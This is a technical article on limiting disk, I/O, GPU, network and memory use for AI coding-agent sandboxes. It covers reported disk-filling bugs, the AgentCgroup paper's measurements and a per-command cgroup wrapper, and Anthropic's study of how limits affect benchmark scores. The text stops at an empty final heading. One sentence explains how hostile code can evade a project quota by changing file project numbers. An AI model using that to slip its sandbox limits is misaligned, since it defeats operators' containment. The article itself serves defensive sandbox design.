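A command that stays within its CPU, memory and process limits can still fill the disk. The ulimit `RLIMIT_FSIZE` caps the size of each file, but no ulimit or cgroup controller caps the total disk space a sandbox's files use. To limit the total, an operator needs a file system quota or a separate disk of fixed size.

### A limit on each file

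This command runs the tests with a limit of 1 GiB on every file they write:

```
prlimit --fsize=1073741824 bash -c "pytest -n 4"
```

If a write would take a file past the limit, the kernel writes only the part that fits. When the program then tries to write more, the kernel sends SIGXFSZ, which ends the process by default, according to Arch Linux's copy of the `getrlimit` manual page. Bash prints "File size limit exceeded" and reports exit code 153. If the program catches the signal, the write fails with EFBIG ("File too large"). The POSIX manual page *getrlimit(3p)* specifies the same error for programs that ignore the signal. Python ignores SIGXFSZ, so a script gets an `OSError` and can clean up.

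Without such a clean-up, a file of exactly 1 GiB stays on the disk. If the agent was downloading a 3 GiB archive, a later command may report that the archive is corrupt, and the agent may wrongly attribute the error to the server.

Shells use different units for file size limits, so `ulimit -f 1048576` means 1 GiB in Bash but 512 MiB in dash, the default `/bin/sh` on Debian and Ubuntu.

A file-size limit stops a single runaway log early. But under a 1 GB limit, a process can still write a thousand 1 GB files, a terabyte in total.

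### A terabyte of build files

In June 2026, a user of the Cursor editor found that two containers had nearly filled a Mac's 2 TB disk. The report, *Devcontainer `/tmp/cursor-sandbox-cache` grew to ~1.15 TB inside OrbStack/Docker writable layers*, gives their sizes as 1.08 TB and 160 GB. Cursor's sandbox redirects build tools' caches to a directory under `/tmp`, and Cursor didn't delete the old ones. The larger container had 264 cache directories, 218 of which contained compiled Rust code. They had built up since February, at an average of about 9 GB a day.

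The user's project folders looked normal because the caches were in the containers' writable layers. A writable layer holds the files that a container creates or changes outside its mounted folders, and it survives a restart. Deleting the caches raised the Mac's free space from about 210 GiB to 1.2 TiB. Cursor's staff confirmed the bug and suggested deleting old caches on a schedule or moving them to a separate volume.

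A limit of 1 GB per file would have had no effect, since the largest files in the user's listing were about 0.7 GB.

Disks can also fill within hours. In skarol.dev's *Where did my disk go?* (2026), an iOS developer describes running two or three agents at once. The agents' build tool kept a full copy of the test files, 6 to 7 GB, for each run. One afternoon of tests left 96 GB behind and filled the disk twice.

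### Limiting total space

A project quota limits the space that a directory and everything inside it can take up. XFS and ext4, two common Linux file systems, both support it. The operator first mounts the file system with the `prjquota` option. On XFS, these commands then set a limit for one sandbox:

```
xfs_quota -x -c 'project -s -p /srv/sandbox-a 42' /srv
xfs_quota -x -c 'limit -p bhard=20g ihard=500000 42' /srv
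```

The first command gives the directory and its contents the project number 42, which new files inherit. The second limits everything with that number to a total of 20 GiB and 500,000 files and directories. Once the sandbox reaches the limit, further writes fail with "No space left on device" on XFS and "Disk quota exceeded" on ext4. Older user quotas count files by owner, so two sandboxes running under the same account would share one allowance.

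In a container without its own user namespace, hostile code can evade a project quota by changing the project number of files it owns, so they no longer count towards the sandbox's limit. The kernel blocks this change from inside a user namespace.

Docker can set a project quota on a container's writable layer with `docker run --storage-opt size=20G`. With the overlay2 storage driver, this works only if Docker's data is on an XFS file system with project quotas turned on. On ext4, which Ubuntu uses by default, Docker fails to create the container.

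The option doesn't cover mounted project folders, volumes or Docker's build cache. In *Disk space exhaustion when leaving Codex open*, a thread about OpenAI's coding agent Codex, one user reported about half a terabyte of Docker build cache after test runs that each rebuilt five containers. Docker also saves the output of a container's main process on the host. In its traditional `json-file` format, this log has no size limit unless the operator sets one, for example with `--log-opt max-size=10m`.

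By default, the kubelet enforces Kubernetes' `ephemeral-storage` limit by measuring each pod's disk use at intervals and evicting any pod that is over its limit. A fast command can therefore fill the disk between two measurements, and the eviction ends the whole pod and deletes its writable layer.

A fixed-size virtual disk avoids most of these gaps. A virtual machine normally has one. For a container, an operator can create a 20 GiB file, format it as a file system and mount it in the sandbox. Even root inside a virtual machine can't enlarge the disk. However, many virtual disks take up space on the host only as they fill. Fifty 20 GiB disks can be created on a host with 500 GiB of space, but the host runs out when they are half full on average. The virtual machines may then get disk errors or stop, even though their own disks appear to have space left.

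For temporary files, `docker run --tmpfs /tmp:size=512m` creates a tmpfs with a fixed size. Files stored there also count towards the memory limit, so it suits small files but not large builds. Another Cursor user reported that a single Rust build wrote 40 GB to the sandbox cache.

Some agent runtimes limit total file storage themselves. Rivet's agentOS stores files in a virtual file system with a cap on total bytes, and writes that would exceed the cap fail with a no-space error.

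### Running out of inodes

A disk can be unable to hold new files while gigabytes are still free, because every file and directory needs an inode, a record of its size, owner and location on the disk. ext4 fixes the number of inodes when the filesystem is created, by default at one for every 16 KiB of space, so a 20 GiB disk has about 1.3 million. A small file usually takes up one 4 KiB block, so that many small files use up all the inodes but fill only 5 GiB, and the other 15 GiB can't hold any new files.

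The error is again "No space left on device". Atlassian's *Bamboo and/or agents fail with "No space left on device"* describes this failure on build servers. `df -h` shows free space and `df -i` shows free inodes, so an agent should run both.

The average file size determines whether a disk runs out of space or inodes first. Jolg42, in *Codex Desktop continuously generates Crashpad pending dumps, growing without any limit*, counted 54,504 crash files from a single day, totaling 4.9 GB. That is about 90 KB per file, so a default ext4 disk would run out of space long before it ran out of inodes. JavaScript packages are more likely to use up the inodes, because they often contain thousands of tiny files. XFS creates inodes as it needs them, so it rarely runs out unless a quota limits their number.

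Rivet's virtual file system allows 16,384 inodes by default. A large JavaScript project can exceed that with its dependencies alone, so the operator may have to raise the limit before the agent can install them.

### Limiting disk traffic

The io controller limits how fast a group reads and writes. These commands limit `sandbox-a` to writing 50 MiB per second to one disk:

```
cd /sys/fs/cgroup
echo "+io" > cgroup.subtree_control
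echo "8:0 wbps=52428800" > sandbox-a/io.max
```

The `lsblk` command prints the disk's number, here `8:0`, which must refer to a whole disk and not a partition. `io.max` can also limit read speed (`rbps`) and the number of read or write operations per second (`riops` and `wiops`). When a group reaches a limit, the kernel delays its requests without returning an error. Heo notes that short bursts above the limit are allowed.

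A write limit of 50 MiB per second keeps the disk responsive for other sandboxes and gives an operator time to react, but it doesn't cap how much space a command uses. A runaway command writing at that rate still fills 100 GiB in about 34 minutes.

The `io.weight` file divides a disk's time between busy sibling groups, as `cpu.weight` does for the processor. But the kernel mechanism behind it is off by default, so on many hosts changing `io.weight` has no effect. An operator has to turn the mechanism on for each disk in the root cgroup's `io.cost.qos` file, or use the BFQ disk scheduler, which has its own weights.

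Heavy disk writes can wear out a drive without filling it. In June 2026, 1996fanrui reported in *Codex SQLite feedback logs can write ~640 TB/year* that Codex was constantly writing diagnostic messages to a local database. According to Notebookcheck, the drive had received about 37 TB of writes in 21 days, and a typical 1 TB drive is rated for about 600 TB. At that pace, the bug could use up the rated lifetime of such a drive in less than a year.

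A disk quota wouldn't have caught this. *The 640 TB Bug* (2026) explains that Codex deleted old entries as it added new ones, so the database file stayed the same size. But the user who started the OpenAI forum thread reported a disk that kept filling up, apparently because of the temporary file in which the database records recent changes. The `io.max` limit in the example wouldn't have helped either, because 37 TB in 21 days averages only about 20 MB per second.

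The `wbytes` figure in a group's `io.stat` file would have shown the problem, because it counts all the bytes the group has written to a disk. No cgroup setting caps that total, so a supervising program has to watch it.

### Delayed writes

When a program writes to a file, the kernel normally copies the data into the page cache and reports success immediately. It writes the data to disk later, in a step called writeback. If a command writes 500 MiB and exits within a second, most of that data may be written to disk after the command exits. A harness that reads `io.stat` right at exit will undercount the command's disk writes.

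When the memory and io controllers are both on, the kernel also applies a group's `io.max` to delayed writes. It assigns each file to one group and counts all of the file's delayed writes towards that group. If another group writes most of the file's data for some time, the kernel reassigns the file to that group. Heo warns that when several groups write to the same file at once, much of the traffic is likely to count towards the wrong group. This could happen when two sandboxes share a log file or a database.

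Only ext2, ext4, Btrfs, F2FS and XFS support this tracking. On any other file system, delayed writes count towards the root cgroup, so the sandbox's limit doesn't slow them.

A low `io.max` can also make a sandbox short of memory, because changed data stays in the page cache until it is written to disk. The kernel slows a program that writes data much faster than the disk can accept it, so a command may write quickly for a few seconds and then almost stop.

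### What the agent sees when the disk is full

Containers on one host usually keep their writable layers on the same disk. Suppose a build in `sandbox-a` takes up the last free space. Writes then start to fail in `sandbox-b` as well, although the agent there has used very little. The table shows what that agent may see:

| What the agent in `sandbox-b` does | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Commits a change with Git | An error ending in "No space left on device" |
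| Runs `python make_config.py > config.json` | An empty or incomplete `config.json`, because the shell empties the old file before Python starts |
| Adds a row to an SQLite database | "database or disk is full" |
| Compiles a program | A linker error, or an incomplete file that breaks a later build |
| Searches the source code | Normal output, because reading needs no new space |

Truncated files can still cause trouble after someone frees space. The iOS developer's builds failed because of a half-written cache, with a message that a file "has been modified since the module file" was built. Another build printed 23 lines about an "unexpected incomplete target" before giving the real cause on the last line, so an agent that reads only the beginning of the output would miss it.

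A harness can protect the files it edits by writing each new version to a temporary file and then renaming it over the original. If the disk is full, the write fails and the original stays intact.

A small disk for temporary files can fill up while the main disk is nearly empty. *Cursor fills /tmp with ~2.9 GB cursor-sandbox-cache* describes an Ubuntu computer with 388 GB free on its main disk and a 3.6 GB tmpfs at `/tmp`. Cursor's cache took up 2.9 GB of the tmpfs, and shell commands started failing with "cannot create temp file for here-document: Disk quota exceeded". Agents often create files using here-documents, which are blocks of text inside a shell command.

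The tmpfs at `/tmp` was 80% full but still had 734 MB free, so the cause was probably a per-user quota. Recent systemd releases limit ordinary users to 80% of a tmpfs at `/tmp` by default. An agent that sees this error should check `/tmp` as well as the project's disk, and shouldn't assume that free space in `df` rules out a quota.

Deleting files doesn't always free space. The kernel keeps a deleted file's data until every process that has the file open closes it. The user who started the OpenAI forum thread wrote a script that deleted Codex's log file and ended the Codex processes to free the space. Deleting a copy may also free little space, because some file systems let several copies share the same data. The iOS developer deleted a folder that `du` listed at 3 GB and got back only about 90 MB.

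An operator can reduce the damage by keeping the harness's logs and the host's own files on a different disk from the sandboxes. ext4 also reserves 5% of its space for root by default so that an administrator can still clean up a full disk. But if the agent's commands run as root in a container without a user namespace, the kernel treats them as the host's root user, so they may be able to use up the reserve.

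### GPU memory

The limits in `memory.max` don't cover memory on a graphics card. Linux 6.14, released in March 2025, added a separate controller for it called dmem, as *History log of /linux/Documentation/core-api/cgroup.rst* records. With the controller on, an operator can limit a group to 1 GiB on one card by writing a line like this to its `dmem.max` file:

```
drm/0000:03:00.0/vram0 1073741824
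```

When a request for the card's memory would exceed the group's limit, the dmem controller rejects it with EAGAIN, according to *kernel/cgroup*, the change that introduced the controller. The graphics driver can then try to move some of the group's older data out of the card's memory. If that doesn't free enough, the program's request fails. dmem has no equivalent of `memory.high`, which slows a program down instead of rejecting its request.

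The controller works only with drivers that support it. The patches that Ripard (2025) submitted for the first version covered only Intel's xe driver. The `dmem.capacity` file in the root cgroup lists the memory the controller can limit, so an operator can read it to check whether a particular card is supported. If the card isn't listed, `dmem.max` has no effect on it.

When a driver moves data from the card to ordinary RAM, it is unclear which limit should cover it. In *cgroup/dmem*, Chanudet (2026) proposed letting administrators count memory under dmem towards the memory controller as well.

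No cgroup controller limits GPU computing time. Most coding tasks don't need a GPU, so the safest choice is to give the sandbox no access to one. If an agent needs one, some Nvidia data-centre cards can be divided into parts with fixed amounts of memory.

### Network traffic, elapsed time and remote services

Cgroups have no setting that limits how much data a sandbox sends or receives. At 100 megabits per second, a script can upload about 1 TB in a day, and a cloud provider may charge for it. An operator can limit the speed with the kernel's traffic-control tool `tc`. To cap the total, the operator needs a program that counts the bytes and cuts the connection at the limit. systemd can do the counting for a service with `IPAccounting=yes`.

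Elapsed time has no kernel limit either, so the harness or a service manager has to enforce one. With systemd, `RuntimeMaxSec=3600` ends a service after an hour. Rivet's agentOS has separate limits for CPU time and elapsed time. By default it stops JavaScript after 30 seconds of CPU time but sets no limit on elapsed time, because some JavaScript programs are meant to run for a long time. It stops Python programs after five minutes of elapsed time.

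Remote services are harder to limit from the sandbox. A request that starts fifty cloud servers needs only a few kilobytes of memory and almost no CPU time, and the servers keep running after the sandbox shuts down, so the operator has to set spending limits with the provider and give the agent access keys with few permissions.

Researchers have shown that the kernel does some work for a container without charging that work to the container's cgroup, even for resources that have a controller.

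### Summary of the mechanisms

| Mechanism | What it counts | What happens at the limit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cpu.weight` | A group's share of CPU time when siblings compete | Threads wait longer | Use of idle cores |
| `cpu.max` | A group's CPU time in each period | Threads wait for the next period | Total CPU time over a long run |
| `cpuset.cpus` | The cores a group may use | Threads take turns on those cores | Other groups on the same cores |
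| `memory.high` | A group's memory | The kernel reclaims memory and slows the group | Slow growth beyond the limit |
| `memory.max` | A group's memory | The kernel reclaims memory, then kills a process | Swap and GPU memory |
| `pids.max` | Processes and threads in a group | New ones fail with EAGAIN | The memory and CPU time they use |
| `io.weight` | A group's share of disk time | Requests wait longer | Disk space, and disks where weights are off |
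| `io.max` | A group's disk traffic per second | Requests wait | Disk space and total bytes written |
| `dmem.max` | A group's GPU memory | Requests for more fail | GPU time and unsupported drivers |
| `RLIMIT_AS` | One process's reserved addresses | New reservations fail with ENOMEM | The total for all processes |
| `RLIMIT_CPU` | One process's CPU seconds | SIGXCPU, then SIGKILL | Child processes and time spent waiting |
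| `RLIMIT_NPROC` | One user ID's processes and threads | New ones fail with EAGAIN | Root on the host |
| `RLIMIT_NOFILE` | One process's file descriptors | Opening a file fails with EMFILE | The total for all processes |
| `RLIMIT_FSIZE` | The size of each file | SIGXFSZ or EFBIG | The number of files |
| Project quota | Space and inodes used by a directory tree | Writes fail with a no-space or quota error | Files outside the tree |
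| Fixed-size virtual disk | Everything stored on that disk | Writes fail with a no-space error | A shortage of space on the host |
| Sized tmpfs | Files in that tmpfs | Writes fail with a no-space error | Files stored elsewhere |
| Harness timeout | Elapsed time of one command | The harness stops the command | Processes that the harness fails to kill |

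## Measured memory and CPU use of coding agents, and limits set per command

To choose a value for `memory.max` or `cpu.max`, an operator needs to know how much memory and CPU time an agent's commands use. Zheng and colleagues measured both in their paper AgentCgroup. Their agents used little memory most of the time, with bursts of a second or two that sometimes used many times as much. They argue that a single limit on the whole container suits this pattern badly, and they built a controller, also called AgentCgroup, that limits each command separately.

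### 144 runs without limits

The tasks came from SWE-rebench, a benchmark made from real issues in open-source projects. Each run had its own container in Podman, a program similar to Docker, on a machine with 24 cores and 128 GB of RAM. Claude Code attempted 111 tasks with GLM-4.7-Flash, which ran on a graphics card in that machine, and 33 of the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, which runs on Anthropic's servers.

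Zheng and colleagues set no resource limits. They recorded each container's CPU and memory use once a second and noted when each tool call began and ended.

| Measurement | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 33 | 111 |
| Average length of a run | 5.8 minutes | 10.8 minutes |
| Average CPU use, as a share of one core | 13.2% | 7.6% |
| Average memory early in the run | 183 MB | 188 MB |
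| Share of the time spent in tool calls | 50.6% | 35.9% |
| Share of memory bursts above 300 MB that fell in tool calls | 98.5% | 67.3% |
| Share of the time spent repeating the same tests | 7.4% | 20.5% |

The harness accounted for the baseline of about 185 MB, and commands caused most of the variation above it. During the first half of a run, when the model did most of its reading, total memory use usually stayed between 185 and 200 MB. It peaked on average about 65% of the way through, when the agent was running tests.

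With GLM, a third of the bursts happened outside tool calls. One possible reason is that earlier commands left memory in use, since GLM repeated its tests more often, up to 56 times in a row.

The type of command made a large difference. In the table, "95th percentile" means that 95% of the commands of that type added less.

| Type of command | Memory it added |
|---|---|
| Looking through files | 4.5 MB on average |
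| Git | 13.5 MB on average |
| Installing packages | About 233 MB at the 95th percentile |
| Running tests, with GLM | 234 MB at the 95th percentile |
| Running tests, with Haiku | 518 MB at the 95th percentile |

The project mattered even more. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB in the lightest task to about 4 GB in the heaviest, with scientific software using the most and command-line tools the least. CPU use was a poor guide to memory use, because in most tasks one tended to fall as the other rose, while in some they rose together.

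### Whether memory or CPU runs out first

Zheng and colleagues conclude that memory, not CPU time, limits how many agents fit on a machine. If an operator reserves 2 to 4 GB for each agent's peak memory use, 128 GB is enough for 32 to 64 agents. Even 64 agents using Haiku would use only about 8.4 of the 24 cores on average (64 × 0.132).

That conclusion assumes that the operator reserves each agent's peak memory. About 182 Haiku agents would keep all 24 cores busy, with about 700 MB of RAM for each. An operator who reserves less than that per agent will run out of CPU time before RAM.

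### Time spent outside the model

The newest version of the paper gives two figures for the share of a run spent outside the model, 56–74% in the abstract and 55–60% in the conclusion. The first range matches the breakdown that Zheng and colleagues published in their own summary:

| Part of the run | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the container and the agent | 47.7% | 31.0% |
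| Tool calls | 25.9% | 25.5% |
| Waiting for the model | 26.4% | 43.5% |

The Haiku figures probably understate the model's share because they count subagent calls as tool time, and a subagent spends part of that time waiting for a model. These calls took about 100 seconds each and made up nearly half of Haiku's tool time.

The 47.7% startup share is hard to reconcile with the other figures. It would be about 2.8 minutes of an average Haiku run, but the summary lists container startup as 26.5 seconds on average and 97 seconds at most. Starting Claude Code would have to take up the remaining time, yet the paper describes Podman's work as the larger part of startup. Podman had to adjust file ownership in images of 2.9 to 17.3 GB, so a setup that avoids this step would start faster.

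### How much the headline figures prove

Zheng and colleagues report a peak-to-average memory ratio of 15.4. They compare it with about 1.5 for serverless functions, which are short programs a cloud provider runs on request, and 2 to 3 for microservices, the small services that make up many web applications.

The peak-to-average memory ratio of 15.4 comes from the most extreme task, in pydicom, where memory peaked at 4,060 MB and averaged 264 MB. In the lightest task, memory peaked at 197 MB, barely above the harness's own 185 MB, so the ratio must have been close to 1. Operators can treat 15.4 as a warning about what can happen, but not as a typical value.

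There is less evidence that the same task varies from run to run. One task, in the data tool dvc, took 402, 222 and 259 seconds in three runs, so the slowest run took 1.8 times as long as the fastest. The agent solved it differently each time. Zheng and colleagues report times for these runs but not memory, so the comparison doesn't show that peak memory varies too. If all three runs used the same test suite, their peaks could have been very similar.

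Memory was also sampled only once a second, so short peaks could be missed. At the fastest recorded growth, almost 3 GB in one second, a command could take up a gigabyte and release it between two readings, so the true peaks may be higher than the published ones. The estimate that bursts last one to two seconds is also imprecise, because a burst that appears in a single reading could have lasted anywhere from a few milliseconds to nearly two seconds.

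### Was the leftover memory only cache?

Zheng and colleagues measured memory with `podman stats`. If that command includes page cache in its memory figures, the 502 MB that repeated test runs left in use could be harmless.

The memory figure from `podman stats` doesn't count page cache. On cgroup version 2, Debian's *memory_linux.go*, a file from the library Podman uses, reads a container's memory use from the `anon` entry in `memory.stat`, which covers program memory only. Podman's *stats_linux.go* passes that figure on as the container's memory use. The two figures match in an openSUSE bug report, *podman stats doesn't show the MEM USAGE*, which lists 21.7 MB from `podman stats` and 21,700,608 bytes of `anon` for one container. The paper doesn't give its Podman version, but an older release of the library in Debian reads the same entry.

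So the growth was in memory used by running programs, either the harness itself or programs left over from an earlier test run. Files in `/dev/shm` can't explain it because they count as `shmem`, and test processes that had already ended no longer held memory. The container's total doesn't show whether the harness or the leftover programs grew. The two need different remedies, because a harness can kill leftover programs after each command, but growth in its own memory continues until it restarts.

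For the same reason, the published peaks leave out tmpfs files and kernel data, which count towards `memory.max`. An operator who bases a limit on these peaks should add room for both.

### One limit for the whole container

With a fixed `memory.max` of 4,060 MB, the pydicom task can finish, but it uses only 264 MB on average, so about 93% of the allowance is idle. With a limit near the average, the kernel kills the first large test run. Any limit in between also fails, because the tests need the full 4,060 MB for a second or two.

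The idle 93% is wasted only if the operator reserves that memory for the agent, and `memory.max` sets a limit without reserving anything. Suppose 100 agents as heavy as the pydicom one share the 128 GB machine, each with a limit of about 4 GB. Between bursts they use 230 MB each, or 23 GB in total, which leaves 105 GB, enough for 27 bursts at once. If each agent is at its peak 2% of the time, independently of the others, an average of two are at their peak at any moment, and the machine will almost never run out of memory.

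This over-commitment is much riskier on a small host. Ten such agents on a machine with 8 GB leave 5.7 GB free, enough for one burst of 3.8 GB but not for two. By the same calculation, two or more bursts overlap 1.6% of the time, or about ten seconds in every ten minutes. Agents that start the same task together may overlap far more often, because their memory use tends to peak at a similar stage.

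Zheng and colleagues also reject setting `memory.high` on the whole container, because the kernel can't distinguish the harness's memory from a test's and may slow the harness down. Separate cgroups for the harness and the commands avoid that. But a single cgroup for all commands still gives `git status` the same limit as a full test run. If a simple file search goes wrong, it can take as much memory as the heaviest test before the kernel stops it.

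The limit could instead be based on past use, as Google's Autopilot and Kubernetes' Vertical Pod Autoscaler do for ordinary cloud programs. Zheng and colleagues think this can't work for agents, partly because the amount of text the model writes has almost no correlation with peak memory (−0.14 for Haiku and 0.02 for GLM).

Those correlations compare different tasks, though, and rule out only text length as a predictor. The project itself looks like a much better predictor, since pydicom's resource needs are so different from those of a small command-line tool. An operator whose agents keep working on the same few repositories could probably use earlier runs to set a useful limit for each repository.

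### A cgroup for each command

AgentCgroup puts a small wrapper between the harness and the shell. Claude Code and many other harnesses run a command by starting `bash -c` followed by the command's text, and the wrapper intercepts that call:

1. It creates a new cgroup for the command inside the agent's own group.
2. It moves the command's process into the new group.
3. It waits for the command to finish, then records how long it took and reads its peak memory from `memory.peak`.
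4. It deletes the group.

The harness needs no changes, and the limit on the agent's group still applies.

This part works on a standard kernel. The following simplified wrapper limits each command in `sandbox-c` to 1,500 MiB of memory. The operator saves it as `bash` in a directory that the harness searches before `/bin`.

```
#!/bin/bash
g=/sys/fs/cgroup/sandbox-c/commands/tool_$$
mkdir "$g"
echo 1500M > "$g/memory.max"
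( echo 0 > "$g/cgroup.procs"; exec /bin/bash "$@" )
code=$?
cat "$g/memory.peak" >> /tmp/peaks.log
rmdir "$g"
exit $code
```

The wrapper has to run in the `harness` group and have permission to create groups and move processes. The operator also has to enable the memory controller for the groups inside `commands`. A full version would need to handle project scripts that call `bash`, since each call would get a new group with its own limit.

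If a command leaves a background process running, such as a development server, `rmdir` fails on the command's cgroup. The wrapper can either kill the server with `cgroup.kill` or leave the group in place for as long as the agent needs the server.

Some harnesses send every command to one open shell, so the wrapper runs only once and all the commands share a single group. Tools that run inside the harness's own process, as file editing often does, don't go through the wrapper.

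### Slowing and freezing before killing

The second part of AgentCgroup uses BPF programs, which can react within microseconds. It manages CPU time through sched_ext, an interface that lets a BPF program decide which thread runs next. If the program fails, the kernel goes back to its normal scheduler.

For memory, AgentCgroup relies on kernel patches by Hui Zhu. *Add BPF struct_ops for memory controller* describes a hook called `get_high_delay_ms`. When a group exceeds its `memory.high`, the kernel calls the BPF program, which returns a delay in milliseconds. This lets an operator make a less urgent agent wait while an urgent one continues. The kernel's own formula bases the delay only on how far each group is over its limit.

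If memory is still short, AgentCgroup freezes the less urgent command. It kills processes only as a last resort, because restarting an agent uses a lot of resources.

Slowing or freezing a command doesn't free the memory it already holds. Slowing or freezing helps when another agent is about to finish a burst and release its memory, which is likely if most bursts last only a second or two. It doesn't help if a single command needs more memory than the machine has. Two commands can also block each other if each holds memory the other needs to finish, and then one has to be killed.

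### Declared needs, and a message after a kill

The third part lets the agent indicate how much memory a command will need. Before running the command, the agent can set an environment variable, such as `AGENT_RESOURCE_HINT="memory:high"` for a test suite or `"memory:low"` for reading a file. The wrapper uses this hint to set `memory.high` for the command's cgroup.

When the kernel kills a command for lack of memory, or AgentCgroup slows it too much to recover, the wrapper's message can include the command's peak memory use and a suggestion to try something smaller. An agent that had started the whole test suite might then run one test file at a time.

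This message is easy to adopt separately, since the wrapper or the harness can get the necessary figures from `memory.events` and `memory.peak`.

The declarations seem less reliable. The feedback can correct a declaration that is too low, but an agent that declares a high need for every command gets no feedback. A model may also be unable to judge how much memory a command needs, because the same `pytest` command can need ten times as much in one project as in another. Since agents often rerun the same tests, the wrapper could instead use the peak it recorded last time. That peak includes page cache, so it would sometimes be higher than the command needs.

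### Three replayed runs

Zheng and colleagues tested the memory part by replaying recorded runs, without a live agent. A program requested and released memory in the same pattern as the original agent, but 50 times faster, so a two-second burst lasted 40 milliseconds.

The researchers replayed three runs at once, each in its own cgroup. One run, from the data library dask, had high priority and peaked at 421 MB of memory. The other two were copies of a run from github3.py, a library for using GitHub. They had low priority and peaked at 406 MB each. If all three runs peaked together, they would need 1,233 MB.

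| Total memory | Measurement | Without AgentCgroup | With AgentCgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 MB | Runs that finished | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 1,300 MB | Time within which 95% of the high-priority run's memory requests succeeded | 70.97 ms | 50.14 ms |

In the first test, without AgentCgroup, the kernel killed one of the three runs, which was low-priority. With AgentCgroup, all three runs finished, which the paper reports as a rise in survival from 66% to 100%. The BPF program delayed the low-priority runs 239 times, and the high-priority run took 2.8% longer. In the second test, the slowest memory requests became 29% faster, while the typical request took 0.3% longer.

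The tests show that delaying one group can prevent a kill when memory is about 11% short. They are much weaker evidence that it would help with a task like the pydicom one, whose burst alone would have needed more than three times the total memory available. Zheng and colleagues compared AgentCgroup only with a setup with no isolation between the runs. An operator might get a similar result on a standard kernel by protecting the important run with `memory.low` and setting an ordinary `memory.high` on the others.

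The replay also left out behaviour that depends on the model, so it remains unknown whether agents would declare their needs accurately, or whether they would respond to a kill by running fewer tests, repeating the same command or giving up. Zheng and colleagues include the limited evaluation and the need for a patched kernel among their work's weaknesses, and note that they measured only one harness and one benchmark.

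### The kernel patches

An operator can't install all of AgentCgroup on a standard kernel because Linux includes sched_ext but not the memory hooks. Corbet reported in May 2026 that the kernel had no way to attach this type of BPF program to a cgroup.

Later that month, Zhu (2026) posted version 7 of the patches, *BPF struct_ops for dynamic memory protection and async reclaim*, still as a request for comments. Zhu now presented two main uses. A BPF program could protect an important group's memory only while the group is active, or it could free memory in the background before a group reaches its limit.

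In Zhu's test, the first use let a low-priority group do about 37 times as much work while the important group was idle as a fixed `memory.low` did. Hocko (2026) questioned the second use as well, asking why ordinary programs couldn't free the memory in advance and how the kernel would charge the background work to the right group.

*Reimagining Memory Cgroup (memcg_ext)* (Butt, 2026) proposes a different approach, which is to redesign the memory controller with BPF, drawing on experience with sched_ext. If the kernel adopts that design, Zheng and colleagues would probably have to rewrite the memory part of AgentCgroup. The wrapper and the messages after a kill don't depend on either proposal.

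## How limits change agents' success, and a worked configuration

Zheng and colleagues tested their controller on replayed runs, which can't show whether a limit makes a live agent fail its task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, describes an experiment that tested this with live agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for comparing agents. Each task gives the agent a container with a terminal and a job, such as compiling a program, and automated tests check the result. The benchmark recommends an amount of CPU and memory for each task.

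### One benchmark under six limits

Anthropic ran the tasks on Kubernetes, and its scores didn't match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of pod errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability. The cluster gave each container exactly the recommended memory and killed it as soon as it needed more. The leaderboard's sandbox provider let containers temporarily exceed the recommended amount.

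The engineers then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict limits to none at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time. These are the results they report for three of the settings:

| Limit on each task | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher |
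| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Loosening limits to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly reduced accidental kills. Errors fell by 3.7 points, but the change in score was within the noise (p = 0.40, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large 40% of the time). Anthropic found that most attempts that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway.

Above three times, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt that no longer crashed had succeeded, those successes would explain less than half of the rise. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that work only with plenty of resources, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive test suites. The tasks that gained most included `rstan-to-pystan` and `compile-compcert`, which requires the agent to build a C compiler.

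In the task `bn-fit-modify`, for example, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science, including pandas and scikit-learn. This works under a generous memory limit, but under a tight one the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. The limit therefore determines which approach succeeds, and changing it can reverse two models' ranking on this task.

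The Terminal-Bench experiment doesn't separate the effects of memory and CPU time, since the recommendations cover both. Kubernetes kills containers for using too much memory but only throttles them for using too much CPU time. Some of the improvement above three times the recommendations could therefore come from attempts that had been too slow to finish within the task's time limit.

A second experiment changed only the memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems from SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real issues in open-source projects, ten times each at every memory setting. Scores rose with each increase in memory, but were only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline. Anthropic expected a smaller effect than in the main experiment because these tasks need fewer resources. Other Claude models showed the same trend in the main experiment, though by different amounts. Anthropic hasn't rigorously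 tested other companies' models.

### Reserved memory and the kill threshold

The strict setting failed because it used one number for two purposes. Kubernetes has a separate setting for each:

```
resources:
  requests:
    memory: 2Gi
  limits:
    memory: 6Gi
```

The memory request is the amount Kubernetes reserves for a container when it picks a machine with enough room. The memory limit becomes `memory.max`, the threshold at which the kernel may kill processes in the container. If both are 2 GiB, a test that needs 2.1 GiB for half a second ends the agent's attempt, even if most of the machine's memory is free.

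On a machine with 64 GiB, ignoring what the host itself needs, the choices look like this:

| Request | Limit | Containers that fit | What happens to a 3 GiB burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GiB | 2 GiB | 32 | The kernel kills a process |
| 6 GiB | 6 GiB | 10 | It succeeds |
| 2 GiB | 6 GiB | 32 | It succeeds unless too many other containers are also using a lot |

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both numbers for each task, with a gap wide enough to prevent accidental kills but narrow enough that scores stay about the same at either end. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a limit of three times the recommended amount, and says other benchmarks will need a different multiple.

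With the configuration in the third row, whether an attempt survives a burst in resource use can depend on what other containers on the same machine are doing. This replaces a predictable failure with a rare, random one, which matters for benchmarks. Running fewer containers on each machine reduces that risk.

The evidence that a limit of three times leaves scores unchanged is also weaker than it sounds. A p-value of 0.40 means the experiment didn't detect a difference, but it could easily have missed a real gain of a point or two. Anthropic itself advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the configurations match.

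### How Terminal-Bench recalibrated its tasks

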